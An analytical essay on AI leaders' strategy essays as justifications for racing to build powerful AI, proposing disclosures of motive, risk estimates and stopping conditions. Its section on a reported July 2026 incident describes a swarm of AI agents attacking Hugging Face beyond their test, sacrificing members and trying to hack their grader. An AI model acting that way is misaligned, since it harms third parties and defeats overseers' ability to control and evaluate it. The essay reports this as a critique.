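# AI Leaders' Strategy Essays as Public Justifications for Racing

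## The essays and the race they explain

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are prominent examples. Since early 2023, OpenAI and the chief executives of the three companies, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, have published essays about where AI is going and how they mean to handle it. They all expect enormous benefits from AI, warn that the same systems could do great harm, and continue to build them.

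### What the companies are building

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but its builders define it differently. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman concedes that the term is weakly defined and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. Hassabis sets a higher bar in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), where AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

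Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI" instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most detailed definition in the group. Powerful AI is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use whatever a person working at a computer can use, and it can complete tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it could also run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definitions all describe AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at most intellectual work, and readers can take both terms in that sense wherever an author's exact wording does not matter.

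The choice of term sometimes matters, because the forecasts depend on it. Hassabis thinks AGI is probably only a few years away. Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, gave a forecast for superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, which Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Two thousand days from September 2024 falls in early 2030, and three thousand in late 2032. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. His earliest date has moved later, though both times he allowed that the wait could be much longer.

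### Why they call it valuable and dangerous

The leaders' hopes are mainly about science and medicine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Hassabis expects faster drug discovery, clean energy and new materials, and guesses that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. OpenAI's 2023 essay is more about abundance, in the form of a stronger world economy and help for everyone with almost any mental task.

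The dangers come from the same abilities. A model that can design a medicine may also help someone design a biological weapon, and one that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) took its main example from his own company, Anthropic. He argued that its Claude Mythos Preview model had put it beyond doubt that frontier models pose real cybersecurity risks, and that biological risks might soon follow. Another fear is that people will lose control of AI systems altogether. Alignment is the researchers' term for the work of preventing this. Altman has described it as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. OpenAI said in 2023 that it would be delighted if the risks turned out to be fictitious, but that it would operate as if they were existential, meaning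 that they threaten humanity's survival.

The essays differ considerably in how much space they give to the dangers of AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman acknowledges that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, could do much damage, but he spends most of the essay on how manageable the change will feel. Amodei's January 2026 essay surveys the risks and is 20,000 words long, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

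### Why it is a race

AI has improved along a fairly regular curve, and the regularity explains much of the hurry. Researchers call the pattern scaling laws: add computing power and training tasks, and a model gets predictably better at essentially every mental skill that anyone can measure. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document it. Altman's *Three Observations* gives the relation a rough mathematical form, in which a model's intelligence is about equal to the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it:

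intelligence ≈ log(resources)

Because a logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input grows by the same factor, going from $1 billion to $10 billion buys about as much improvement as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. Despite these diminishing returns, Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He holds that the social and economic value of each further step grows faster than exponentially, and that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, which brings in many more users. Measurements support the scaling laws, at least for the skills that tests capture, but the claim about value is a business judgement from the head of a company that needs the investment.

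A developer that holds its spending steady while a rival multiplies its own can expect to fall behind, and both developers know this in advance.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, adds to the pressure. In June 2025 Altman saw only a "larval version" of it, in which existing tools help researchers make better ones. Fifteen months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this feedback loop.

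Racing means continuing to build more capable AI as fast as rivals do, or nearly so, while believing that the result may be very dangerous. This definition excludes companies that hurry but see no danger, which are competing in the ordinary way, and companies that fear the technology and stay well behind the leaders.

AI leaders use the word "race" themselves. OpenAI's 2023 essay cites a clause in the company's Charter about helping other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. Hassabis writes that "we" are in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress is outpacing understanding. Amodei would resist the label for Anthropic. He distinguishes a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure weakens safety, from a "race to the top", in which a company succeeds commercially with good safety practices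 and so induces rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, but grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The definition of racing concerns pace and belief, and Anthropic has fitted it on both points much as its rivals have, at least until autumn 2026, when Amodei turned towards pacing, which means slowing but not halting the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the essays, the leaders try to settle the separate question of whether there are good reasons for the pace.

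### The texts and what kind of documents they are

| Date | Text | Author | Apparent audience | What it sets out to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | OpenAI, as "we" | The public, governments, other developers | How the company means to approach AGI, with gradual release as the centrepiece |
| 23 September 2024 | *The Intelligence Age* | Altman | General readers | Why deep learning leads towards superintelligence and wide prosperity |
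| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei | Readers who take him for a pessimist | What the world might gain if everything goes right |
| 10 June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Altman | A nervous general public | Why the arrival of superintelligence may feel manageable |
| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei | Readers who know the basics | Which risks powerful AI brings and how to meet them |
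| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | Policymakers, chiefly American | What governments should do in five areas, from public safety to geopolitics |
| 14 July 2026 | *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | Hassabis | The US government and other developers | Why an American-led body should test frontier models |
| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Rival companies and governments | Why AI progress should slow, and three steps for slowing it |
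| 30 November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei | Legislators | An outline of a law on frontier AI, and what Anthropic does voluntarily |

OpenAI's 2023 text is a company statement. Altman's later essays and Amodei's essays appeared on their personal sites, but their personal views are hard to separate from their companies' positions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic, and the September 2026 essay commits the company to a new practice of using embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Part 2 explains why Anthropic exists.

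Readers have disagreed about how to take such writing. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called Altman hardly a disinterested observer, yet recommended reading his essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), which put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000, said that many of Altman's statements sounded like pitches and that this essay's thesis seemed to be that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, since the essay's proposed path starts with solving alignment, but it captures its tone. The newsletter writer thezvi was more favorable to Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judging his essay suitable for readers who know the basics but have not thought hard about the subject, and came away with a mildly better opinion of Anthropic.

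Google DeepMind has produced no comparable series. Its leaders have relied more on interviews, short posts and company papers. In 2026 James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, interviewed Hassabis for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which published the conversation. Hassabis and Amodei also discussed AGI on an episode of the World Economic Forum's podcast. In interviews the questioner sets the agenda, and a speaker can skip the awkward parts of an argument without the omission being obvious.

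Hassabis's July 2026 essay appears to be the fullest first-person statement of strategy from a DeepMind leader. He posted it on his own Substack and signed it with his company title, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called it a personal manifesto. The essay is a policy proposal with a personal preface. The largest part describes a standards body modeled on FINRA, the U.S. financial industry's self-regulator, which would test the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis says little about why his own company should be in the race, beyond his lifelong conviction that AGI, if built and deployed responsibly, would be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented. Amodei answers that question at far greater length, which gives both critics and sympathetic readers more to evaluate.

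*Taking a Responsible Path to AGI*, an April 2025 post on DeepMind's website, introduces a technical safety paper and discusses how to guard against misuse and misalignment. It is written on behalf of a research organisation. More institutional writing has followed from the DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*) and offers a forum to researchers inside and outside Google. Its front page lists Hassabis's essay beside pieces, mostly by other people, on economic policy and on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models.

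None of these texts is a safety framework, a system card or a securities filing, which affects what readers can demand of them. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which tests and safeguards it will apply as its models gain dangerous abilities. A system card reports how a particular model did on such tests. Laws now require some of this disclosure. Amodei lists SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. A securities filing informs investors, and a company that misstates an important fact in one can face penalties.

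No such rule prescribes the contents of an essay. The chief executive chooses the subject and the date, and can leave out what he likes. He can also disclaim precision, as Amodei does when he calls the predictions in *Machines of Loving Grace* guesses and says that nothing in *The Adolescence of Technology* is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. But a system card is written on the assumption that the model exists, and a securities filing on the assumption that the business does. In an essay, a leader can address whether the company should be building the technology at all, and can do so for people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

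### The attack on Hugging Face

Amodei's September essay, on which Part 2 builds, relies heavily on an event of July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (August 2026) reported in "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" that it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Amodei describes a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, sacrificed its own members for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading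 it. He leads a rival company, but he does not treat the failure as OpenAI's alone, and writes that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He also grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He presents this as a worry, not a calculation. Altman's mood in July was different. Fortune (2026) quoted him late that month as thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence. Hassabis had published his essay on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt his call for a standards body.

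## What a public justification has to disclose

No law prescribes the contents of a chief executive's essay, but philosophers have long argued about what people owe to those whom their decisions put at risk. One answer is a public justification, meaning reasons for a decision given openly to the people it affects, in a form they can examine and reject. Philosophers call this subject publicity, in the sense of the opposite of secrecy. Most of them had governments in mind. It is easier to judge whether their arguments also apply to a private company after establishing what a justification is for and what it has to contain.

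### Why reasons should be public

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is "incompatible with publicity". He reasoned that if announcing a principle would turn everybody against the plan, the plan must threaten everybody unjustly. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the territory, so the policy depends on secrecy.

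The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) sets out the limits of the publicity test. As Kant said, a policy can pass the test and still be wrong, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. The result also depends on how specifically the principle is worded. A raid on the local mafia may be just, but it would fail if police announced the date. They could still announce the general principle that police may carry out surprise raids without defeating its purpose.

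Racing passes Kant's test, though that may not count for much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly what they are building and how dangerous they think it is, and doing so has not stopped them. The test has more force against hidden reasons for racing. If a company's real principle was to cite safety only for as long as that helped it raise money, it could not admit this without losing the benefit. Kant also proposed a positive version of the test, under which a principle that can succeed only in public agrees with both justice and politics. Amodei's "race to the top" may partly qualify, because rivals cannot copy a safety practice that they cannot see.

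Sissela Bok applied a test of this kind to deception in *Lying* (1978). She also saw a lie as an exercise of power, because it takes away the knowledge that people need in order to choose, as WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, explains. A person tempted to lie should therefore imagine defending the lie in public. The University of Arkansas' *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* gives a version for counsellors, who should look for a truthful alternative, weigh the moral arguments on each side, and then ask how the public would react if it knew. Leaving something out of an essay is not lying, but it takes away the same power to choose if the missing information would have changed readers' answer.

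John Rawls argued that principles of justice must be public. The rules people live under should not rely on some people's ignorance of them to work. People should be able to know what the rules require, get the facts they need to follow them, and verify whether others comply. G. A. Cohen objected that good faith is often enough. In wartime Britain everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was. Defenders of Rawls can reply that vague duties are tolerable when the burden is small compared with the good they do, but that the need for clear and verifiable rules grows with the burden. People who make large sacrifices deserve to know that others are making theirs. The leaders of AI companies might claim Cohen's exception because they expect AI to do so much good, but AI could also cause a catastrophe for people who never agreed to the risk.

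In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue for deliberative democracy, in which citizens who disagree morally about policy, and their representatives, justify the laws they adopt with reasons that others can accept. *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (Gutmann, 2001) counts publicity and accountability among the principles for judging how well actual democracies do this. Gutmann and Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the opening chapter of a later book, requires that people be able to understand the reasons others give them, which rules out appeals to private revelation. It accepts technical evidence if experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and if citizens have some independent ground for trusting the experts, such as a good record or a system in which experts have reason to check one another.

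An AI company can meet the first condition by writing clearly, but it doesn't control the second, because the grounds for trust have to come from somewhere else. Onora O'Neill made the related argument in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more information does not by itself make people trust more wisely, and that they need ways to check what they hear. A company could publish thousands of pages without helping readers decide whether it deserves their trust.

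Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, made the most direct case against disclosure. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, partly because most people would misapply a complicated moral rule if they knew it. An AI leader could similarly argue that a frank risk estimate would only cause panic and bad laws. The legal philosopher David Luban answered that leaders need some reason to believe their judgement is superior before they act on it, and that whether they have such a reason depends on how they became leaders. AI company executives owe their positions to skill in research, building companies and raising money, which is good evidence that they understand the technology but weak evidence that they will weigh strangers' lives fairly. John Stuart Mill thought publicity did good even when the audience knew less than the speaker, because people who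 must account for their conduct have to work out beforehand how they could defend it.

### Why necessity raises the demand

The leaders' main reason for racing is a necessity claim: a developer must race because abstaining would leave the technology in worse hands. This is a lesser-evil argument, close to what Michael Walzer called the problem of dirty hands. Someone who admits to doing a dangerous thing because the alternative is worse is asking others to accept a comparison, and others cannot judge it without knowing what is being compared.

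Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent if it races and 12 percent if it stays out. Its case for racing rests entirely on that two-point difference. If the 12 percent is correct but the true chance with the developer in the race is 13 percent, it is making the world more dangerous while believing the opposite. A reader who is told only the 10 percent figure learns that the danger is serious, but not whether the decision to race was right.

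Gutmann and Thompson use the Iraq war of 2003 to show how such an argument works in practice. The Bush administration wanted a preventive war, which meant accepting a certain danger now to avoid a worse one later. Almost no one disputed that the world would be better off without Saddam Hussein in power, but critics doubted that he posed an imminent threat and argued that nonmilitary measures might contain him. Part of the evidence was secret, so citizens could not assess it at the time. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* allows for secret evidence if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. When they got that chance, they found the evidence inadequate. The debate did not prevent the war, but critics could later hold the administration to the specific reasons it had given. They would have had much less to disprove if it had said only that the world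 would be safer.

A public justification that appeals to necessity also needs to make clear when necessity stops being a sufficient reason. The Blog of the APA (2026) holds that governments that keep secrets in an emergency, against the principles that normally restrain them, must be able to name other principles that permit the secrecy. It reports Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the deep secrecy around the Manhattan Project, which rests on the view that self-preservation is the most basic business of a democracy. That view could justify almost any measure. Likewise, the need to stay ahead of a worse rival could justify racing at any level of danger, as long as such a rival exists.

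The example with the two percentages shows that people would need three disclosures to judge a necessity claim. The first is a risk estimate with the actual numbers, including those for what happens if the developer abstains. The second is a motive statement covering what the person who chose the numbers gains from the answer. The third is a stopping condition, meaning the circumstances that would reverse the comparison, since it may hold this year and fail the next.

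### The three disclosures

A motive statement names what the author gains from the decision. For the head of an AI company, this includes money, power, fame and the satisfaction of being the one who builds the technology. Such a statement is part of candour, which means saying what one believes and stands to gain, including the parts that weaken one's case. Securities filings disclose some of the same information, but only for investors. A gain does not refute an argument, since people often profit from being right. Knowing about the gain helps readers decide how much scrutiny to give the steps they cannot follow themselves.

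There is some reason to expect AI leaders to leave their own interests out of these essays. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that speakers hide base motives behind impartial reasons because it is hard to appear self-interested in front of an audience. He thought this was mostly good, because speakers who publicly commit to a principle look opportunistic if they drop it when it stops serving them, and they may even come to believe it. The evidence is mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Naurin's research on industry lobbyists in the European Union suggests that they refer to their own interests more in public than in private. But people expect lobbyists to speak for their clients. An executive writing about the future of humanity has more to lose by mentioning his shares, so Elster's account probably fits him better.

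A risk estimate should specify a harm, its likelihood, a period and the conditions under which the likelihood holds. If any one of these is missing, the estimate can be nearly meaningless. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent a year if spread evenly over a century and about 2.1 percent a year if spread over five years, and those rates would justify very different policies. The harm matters just as much, because "going badly" could mean mass unemployment or human extinction. The conditions, which are the easiest part to forget, include whether the estimate covers one company's models or the whole industry's, and whether it assumes that today's safeguards stay in place or that much better ones arrive. A claim that racing is necessary needs at least two estimates, one for racing and one for abstaining, with the same harm and period in both.

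A stopping condition says in advance what would lead a developer to slow down, pause or stop. It has five parts:

- the trigger, meaning the event or finding that sets it off;
- the measure, meaning how anyone would know that the trigger had occurred;
- the decider, the person or body with the power to act on it;
- the action, such as halting training or withdrawing a model;
- the proof, meaning the evidence that will show other people whether the trigger occurred and the action followed.

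A trigger for slowing down is easy to explain away if nobody has said how it will be measured. If nobody is named to make the decision, everyone can wait for somebody else. Proof of a slowdown matters to rivals as well as to the public, because a company that slows down has a fair interest in seeing whether the others have too.

Publishing a stopping condition commits the developer to it, as intended, but may also make a bad condition hard to change. James Madison later said of the US Constitutional Convention that members who had committed themselves publicly at the start would have felt bound to stand their ground, whereas secret discussion left them free to change their minds. A published condition need not be permanent, however. Gutmann and Thompson regard every decision as provisional and open to later challenge. On that view, a developer may revise its conditions if it does so openly,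 gives its reasons and does not wait until the old condition is about to require it to stop.

### The four grades

An organization that chooses what it discloses can look open without being open. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017) begins with a case from 2016, when the director of the FBI published records of the investigation into Hillary Clinton's handling of classified information. The bureau said it did so in the interest of transparency. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked for the same openness about the FBI's failure to recommend prosecutions over the 2008 financial crisis. Transparency alone did not justify releasing one file and not the other. Companies that publish essays also choose what to disclose, so it is fairer to set the list of disclosures in advance and apply it to every company.

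Each disclosure in each text can receive one of four grades. It is absent if the text contains nothing on the matter, or only words that would fit any decision. It is gestured at if the author raises the matter but leaves out a part, or is too vague for anyone to later show that the statement was false or the promise broken. It is stated if every part is present and definite, but readers must take the author's word for the facts. It is checkable if, in addition, someone independent of the author can get the evidence. The top two grades are modeled on Rawls's conditions, since a rule can be definite even when no one can verify compliance with it.

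| | Absent | Gestured at | Stated | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive statement | No mention of the author's gain | A general remark, such as that the company has commercial incentives | What the author gains, with the kind and rough size of each gain | The same, with records that outsiders can consult |
| Risk estimate | No mention of likelihood, or only that every technology has risks | A danger or a number with a part missing | Harm, likelihood, period and conditions | The same, with the evidence and reasoning, so that independent experts can rework the estimate |
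| Stopping condition | Only a promise of care | A promise to slow or stop with a part missing | Trigger, measure, decider, action and proof | The same, with proof that does not depend on the company's word |

Outsiders can check a risk estimate by examining which evidence the author relied on and how the conclusion changes when one assumption does. The outcome is a poor test, because the century happens only once, and a single catastrophe, or its absence, would hardly settle whether 10 percent was right.

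To see the grades at work, imagine a developer whose essay includes a sentence about when it would stop. An absent stopping condition might read:

> We will develop our models with the greatest care.

The company could write this whatever it intended to do. The next version is gestured at:

> We will stop developing our models if they become too dangerous.

This at least concedes that stopping is possible. But "too dangerous" has no definition and nobody in particular has to judge it, so the company could go on training models forever without breaking its word. Here is the stated version:

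> If a model breaks into our simulated hospital network without human help in more than one attempt in ten, our board will halt all larger training runs until our safeguards prevent it, and will publish a report on the tests and the halt.

Now the trigger is a break-in, the measure is one attempt in ten, the board decides, training halts and a report supplies the proof. The company can break this promise, which is what makes it worth something. But the company also runs the test and writes the report. A checkable version takes both out of its hands:

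> If a model breaks into the simulated hospital network without human help in more than one attempt in ten, in tests run by an outside evaluator with access to all our models, our board will halt all larger training runs until the evaluator confirms that our safeguards prevent such break-ins. In that case, the evaluator will also publish its findings and our training records without needing our approval.

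Readers would still want to know who pays the evaluator.

The grades are coarse. An author who names four of the five parts of a stopping condition gets the same grade as one who names a single part, so the missing parts should be noted beside the grade. An essay that directs readers to a fuller document gets credit for what that document contains, because an essay should not have to repeat a technical policy. The grades measure only disclosure. A company could publish a checkable stopping condition with a trigger so extreme that it would be met too late, and a developer that keeps its conditions private might behave very well.

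### Whether private executives owe a justification at all

The obvious objection is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are not public officials and make no laws. Readers expect a chief executive to argue for his company, much as they expect a barrister to argue for a client. A company's ordinary duty to strangers is to obey the law. Gutmann and Thompson seem to support this objection, since they write about citizens and representatives who impose laws on one another.

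But their reason for the duty applies more widely. They hold that decision-makers owe reasons because their decisions bind other people, who should not be mere objects of somebody else's plans. People can avoid a company's car by buying another one, but they cannot opt out of a world that contains a swarm of hostile AI agents. Others have applied publicity outside government. Bruno argues that the ideals of representation, liberty and equality create limited duties of transparency for private as well as public actors. Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), argues that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement, and so for justifying one's behaviour to others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer had attacked him on this point, and the question remains unsettled.

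Imposing risk on others does not fully explain why AI executives owe the public a justification. Motorists and chemical plants also put strangers at risk, and nobody expects a motorist to justify driving in public. In those cases a legislature has decided how much danger to tolerate, and that decision provides most of the justification. The American transparency laws for frontier developers do not set an acceptable level of danger, so the developers are choosing it themselves. If legislatures did set it, the executives would owe the public less explanation.

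A stronger reason for disclosure is that the leaders' companies say they act for humanity. OpenAI states in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the public purpose written into its legal charter is the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind describes its mission in similar terms. Someone who claims to act on other people's behalf can hardly dismiss their questions as none of their business. A trustee may believe in his investment strategy and argue for it, but he still has to show the beneficiaries the accounts.

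Barristers can be one-sided in court because their opponents have access to the evidence and the judge has no stake in the result. When a chief executive writes about the dangers of his own models, his company holds most of the evidence and there is no judge, so comparing him to a barrister doesn't help much either. Once he has made the three disclosures, he can argue his side as hard as he likes.

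Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. AI companies have trade secrets, security details that could help thieves, and test results that could help someone build a weapon. Law and theory already have ways to handle this. Naurin's *Open procedures and public legitimacy* uses Jane Mansbridge's distinction between transparency in process, which opens up the deliberations, and transparency in rationale, which covers the decision and the facts and reasons behind it. The three disclosures need only transparency in rationale. Anthropic would not have to publish the minutes of its board meetings, and there may be good reason not to. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that publicity made expert advisers on central bank boards less willing to voice dissent, and a company deciding whether to halt a training run would want its dissenters to speak up.

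A company can also say openly that it is withholding something. The legal scholar David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy*, contrasts deep secrets, where a small group conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, with shallow ones, where the public knows that it lacks a particular piece of information. A developer that writes "we have a test for biological weapons and will not publish the questions" keeps a shallow secret, and readers can take the gap into account or ask an outside expert to examine the test. The hardest case is probably a very precise stopping condition, because a rival could profit from knowing exactly when the company will pause, or staff could train a model to stay just below the line. Like the police with their raid, the company could publish the rule and give the exact numbers to an evaluator in confidence. Deeks, who writes about classified national security decisions,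 asks whether the people who hear secret reasons can stand in for the public. For AI companies, the answer depends largely on whether the evaluator is free to report that the company has broken the rule.

The objection that candour may hurt a company is harder to answer. An executive who published a large estimate of the chance that his product will cause a disaster, beside the value of his own shares, might lose investors, customers and recruits to a rival who kept quiet. If so, the standard would favour the least candid companies, and a company could justify saying little the way it justifies racing, by arguing that restraint would help its rivals. Experience so far gives this objection only modest support. OpenAI and Amodei have both published grave warnings, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still among the leading developers. But those warnings were about AI in general, and may even flatter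 the companies that build it. A dated estimate for a company's own next model would hurt the company more.

Disclosure is meant to cause some of those losses. Luban suggested that when publicity defeats a plan, the defeat is a sign of injustice only if the opposition rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. By that rule, customers who leave because they have learned how dangerous the developer believes its product to be are responding to a fact that bears on their choice. Business lost because a newspaper misreported a careful estimate is not a sign of injustice. A law requiring the same disclosures from every frontier developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. Without one, the prospect of losing business may excuse an executive who says less than he believes, but it does not help readers judge his decision, so it should not raise the grade. He can still tell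 them that he is withholding his estimate and why, which would lose him much less business than giving the estimate and would let them take the omission into account.

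## The argument that someone worse would build it

Anthropic gives its reason for racing in one sentence, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has quoted. The company calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers that focus on safety at the frontier than to cede that ground to developers that care less about it. This necessity claim has several parts, and a reader may accept some and reject others.

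### The premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Other developers will build the technology whether or not this one takes part.
2. If this developer abstained, a worse actor would lead.
3. By taking part, this developer improves the outcome, through its own conduct or its influence on rivals.
4. By taking part, it speeds up the race only a little.
5. No coordinated stop or slowdown is available.

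If all five claims are true, the developer does less harm by racing than by staying out. An author can easily omit the claims about speed and coordination, because a company sounds responsible without them, but the argument fails if either is false. A careful developer can make the world more dangerous if it greatly speeds everyone up. And if rivals could agree to slow down, a developer would have a better option than racing or abstaining alone.

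| Essay | Others will build it | A worse actor would lead | Taking part helps | It adds little speed | No joint slowdown is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | Asserts that society cannot stop AGI "forever" | Omits it, but fears an autocratic regime with a decisive lead | Argues that gradual release lets society adapt | Omits it, and lists speeding "an unsafe race" as a possible harm | Takes the opposite view and expects developers to slow together at critical moments |
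| Amodei, October 2024 | Asserts that most of it "seems inevitable" | Asserts it of autocracies | Asserts that human choices can change the risks | Omits it, and wants democracies to scale quickly | Omits it, but expects adversaries to accept a bargain once democracies lead |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Argues that the recipe is simple | Argues it of autocracies | Describes safety work that others could copy | Implies it, since others would be "nearly as fast" | Argues it, but allows "a slight moderation" |
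| Amodei, September 2026 | Implies it | Asserts it of autocracies | Asserts it as a "middle way" | Grants that building too fast is reckless | Proposes joint limits on the pace |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Takes a sizable number of capable builders as given | Asserts it of autocracies | Argues it from experience in recruiting | Concedes that being ahead speeds up the field | Keeps it for a stop or pause, drops it for slowing |

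OpenAI's 2023 essay names no rival and does not claim that someone less careful would lead if OpenAI stood aside. OpenAI argues that the upside of AGI is so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. A great upside may explain why people would not want to stop, but it does not show that they could not. The claim is also easy to defend because it covers only a permanent halt, not one lasting two or ten years.

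OpenAI argues more carefully for releasing models early and often. It says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt, that frequent releases help a developer avoid having only one chance to get things right, and that its own best safety work came from its most capable models. These are reasons to build in steps and to have capable models to study. But they would apply equally to a company with no competitors, so they don't justify OpenAI reaching each step before anyone else. OpenAI was more hopeful about coordination than Amodei would be three years later. It thought the most advanced efforts might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models.

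### The comparison in numbers

The argument is a comparison of risk with and without the developer, so it is possible to write it as a sum. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if the developer abstains. If it takes part, the chance falls by 4 points because a safer company leads, and by another 2 because rivals copy some of its practices. It rises by 3 because the race goes faster and leaves less time for safety work:

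20 − 4 − 2 + 3 = 17 percent

Racing is the safer choice by 3 points. Now suppose that the developer was wrong about the speed, and that its presence adds 7 points instead of 3:

20 − 4 − 2 + 7 = 21 percent

The conclusion reverses, even though the company is just as careful and has just as much influence on its rivals as before. The break-even point is 6. In general, a developer lowers the risk by racing only if the harm from acceleration is smaller than the two benefits combined.

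The starting figure of 20 percent cancels out of this comparison. If it were 5 or 50 percent, racing would still come out 3 points ahead or 1 point behind, depending only on the acceleration. It does matter for other decisions, such as whether anyone should build the technology.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. If each of the three adjustments could be off by two percentage points in either direction, the chance of catastrophe with the developer in the race could be anywhere from 11 to 23 percent. An honest executive with that much uncertainty would have to say he believes his company reduces the risk but can't rule out that it makes catastrophe more likely.

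The case for racing also depends on an estimate of whether racing or abstaining makes a joint slowdown more likely. Suppose that a joint slowdown would cut the risk to 10 percent, and that rivals would agree to one half the time if the developer stayed out and campaigned for it, but only one time in ten if it raced. The average risk would then be 15 percent if the developer abstained and 16.3 percent if it raced, even with the favourable figure of 17 percent for a race without a deal. Amodei could fairly reply that racing should make a deal more likely, because rivals are more likely to listen to a company at the frontier than to one that has left it.

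Amodei comes closest to stating the comparison in Part 2, where he writes that a company operating as Anthropic set out to do could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. He says he thinks the company's track record validates the strategy, but he gives no figure for the reduction or for any of its parts. OpenAI's 2023 essay gives no such figures either.

Precise percentages would probably be spurious, and an executive might reasonably decline to give them, but some of the inputs are easier to determine. Anthropic's staff could estimate how many months later rivals would have reached their current abilities if the company had never released a model. They could also list, with dates, the safety practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did. Readers would learn more from even a rough ranking of the benefits and the acceleration than from the conclusion alone.

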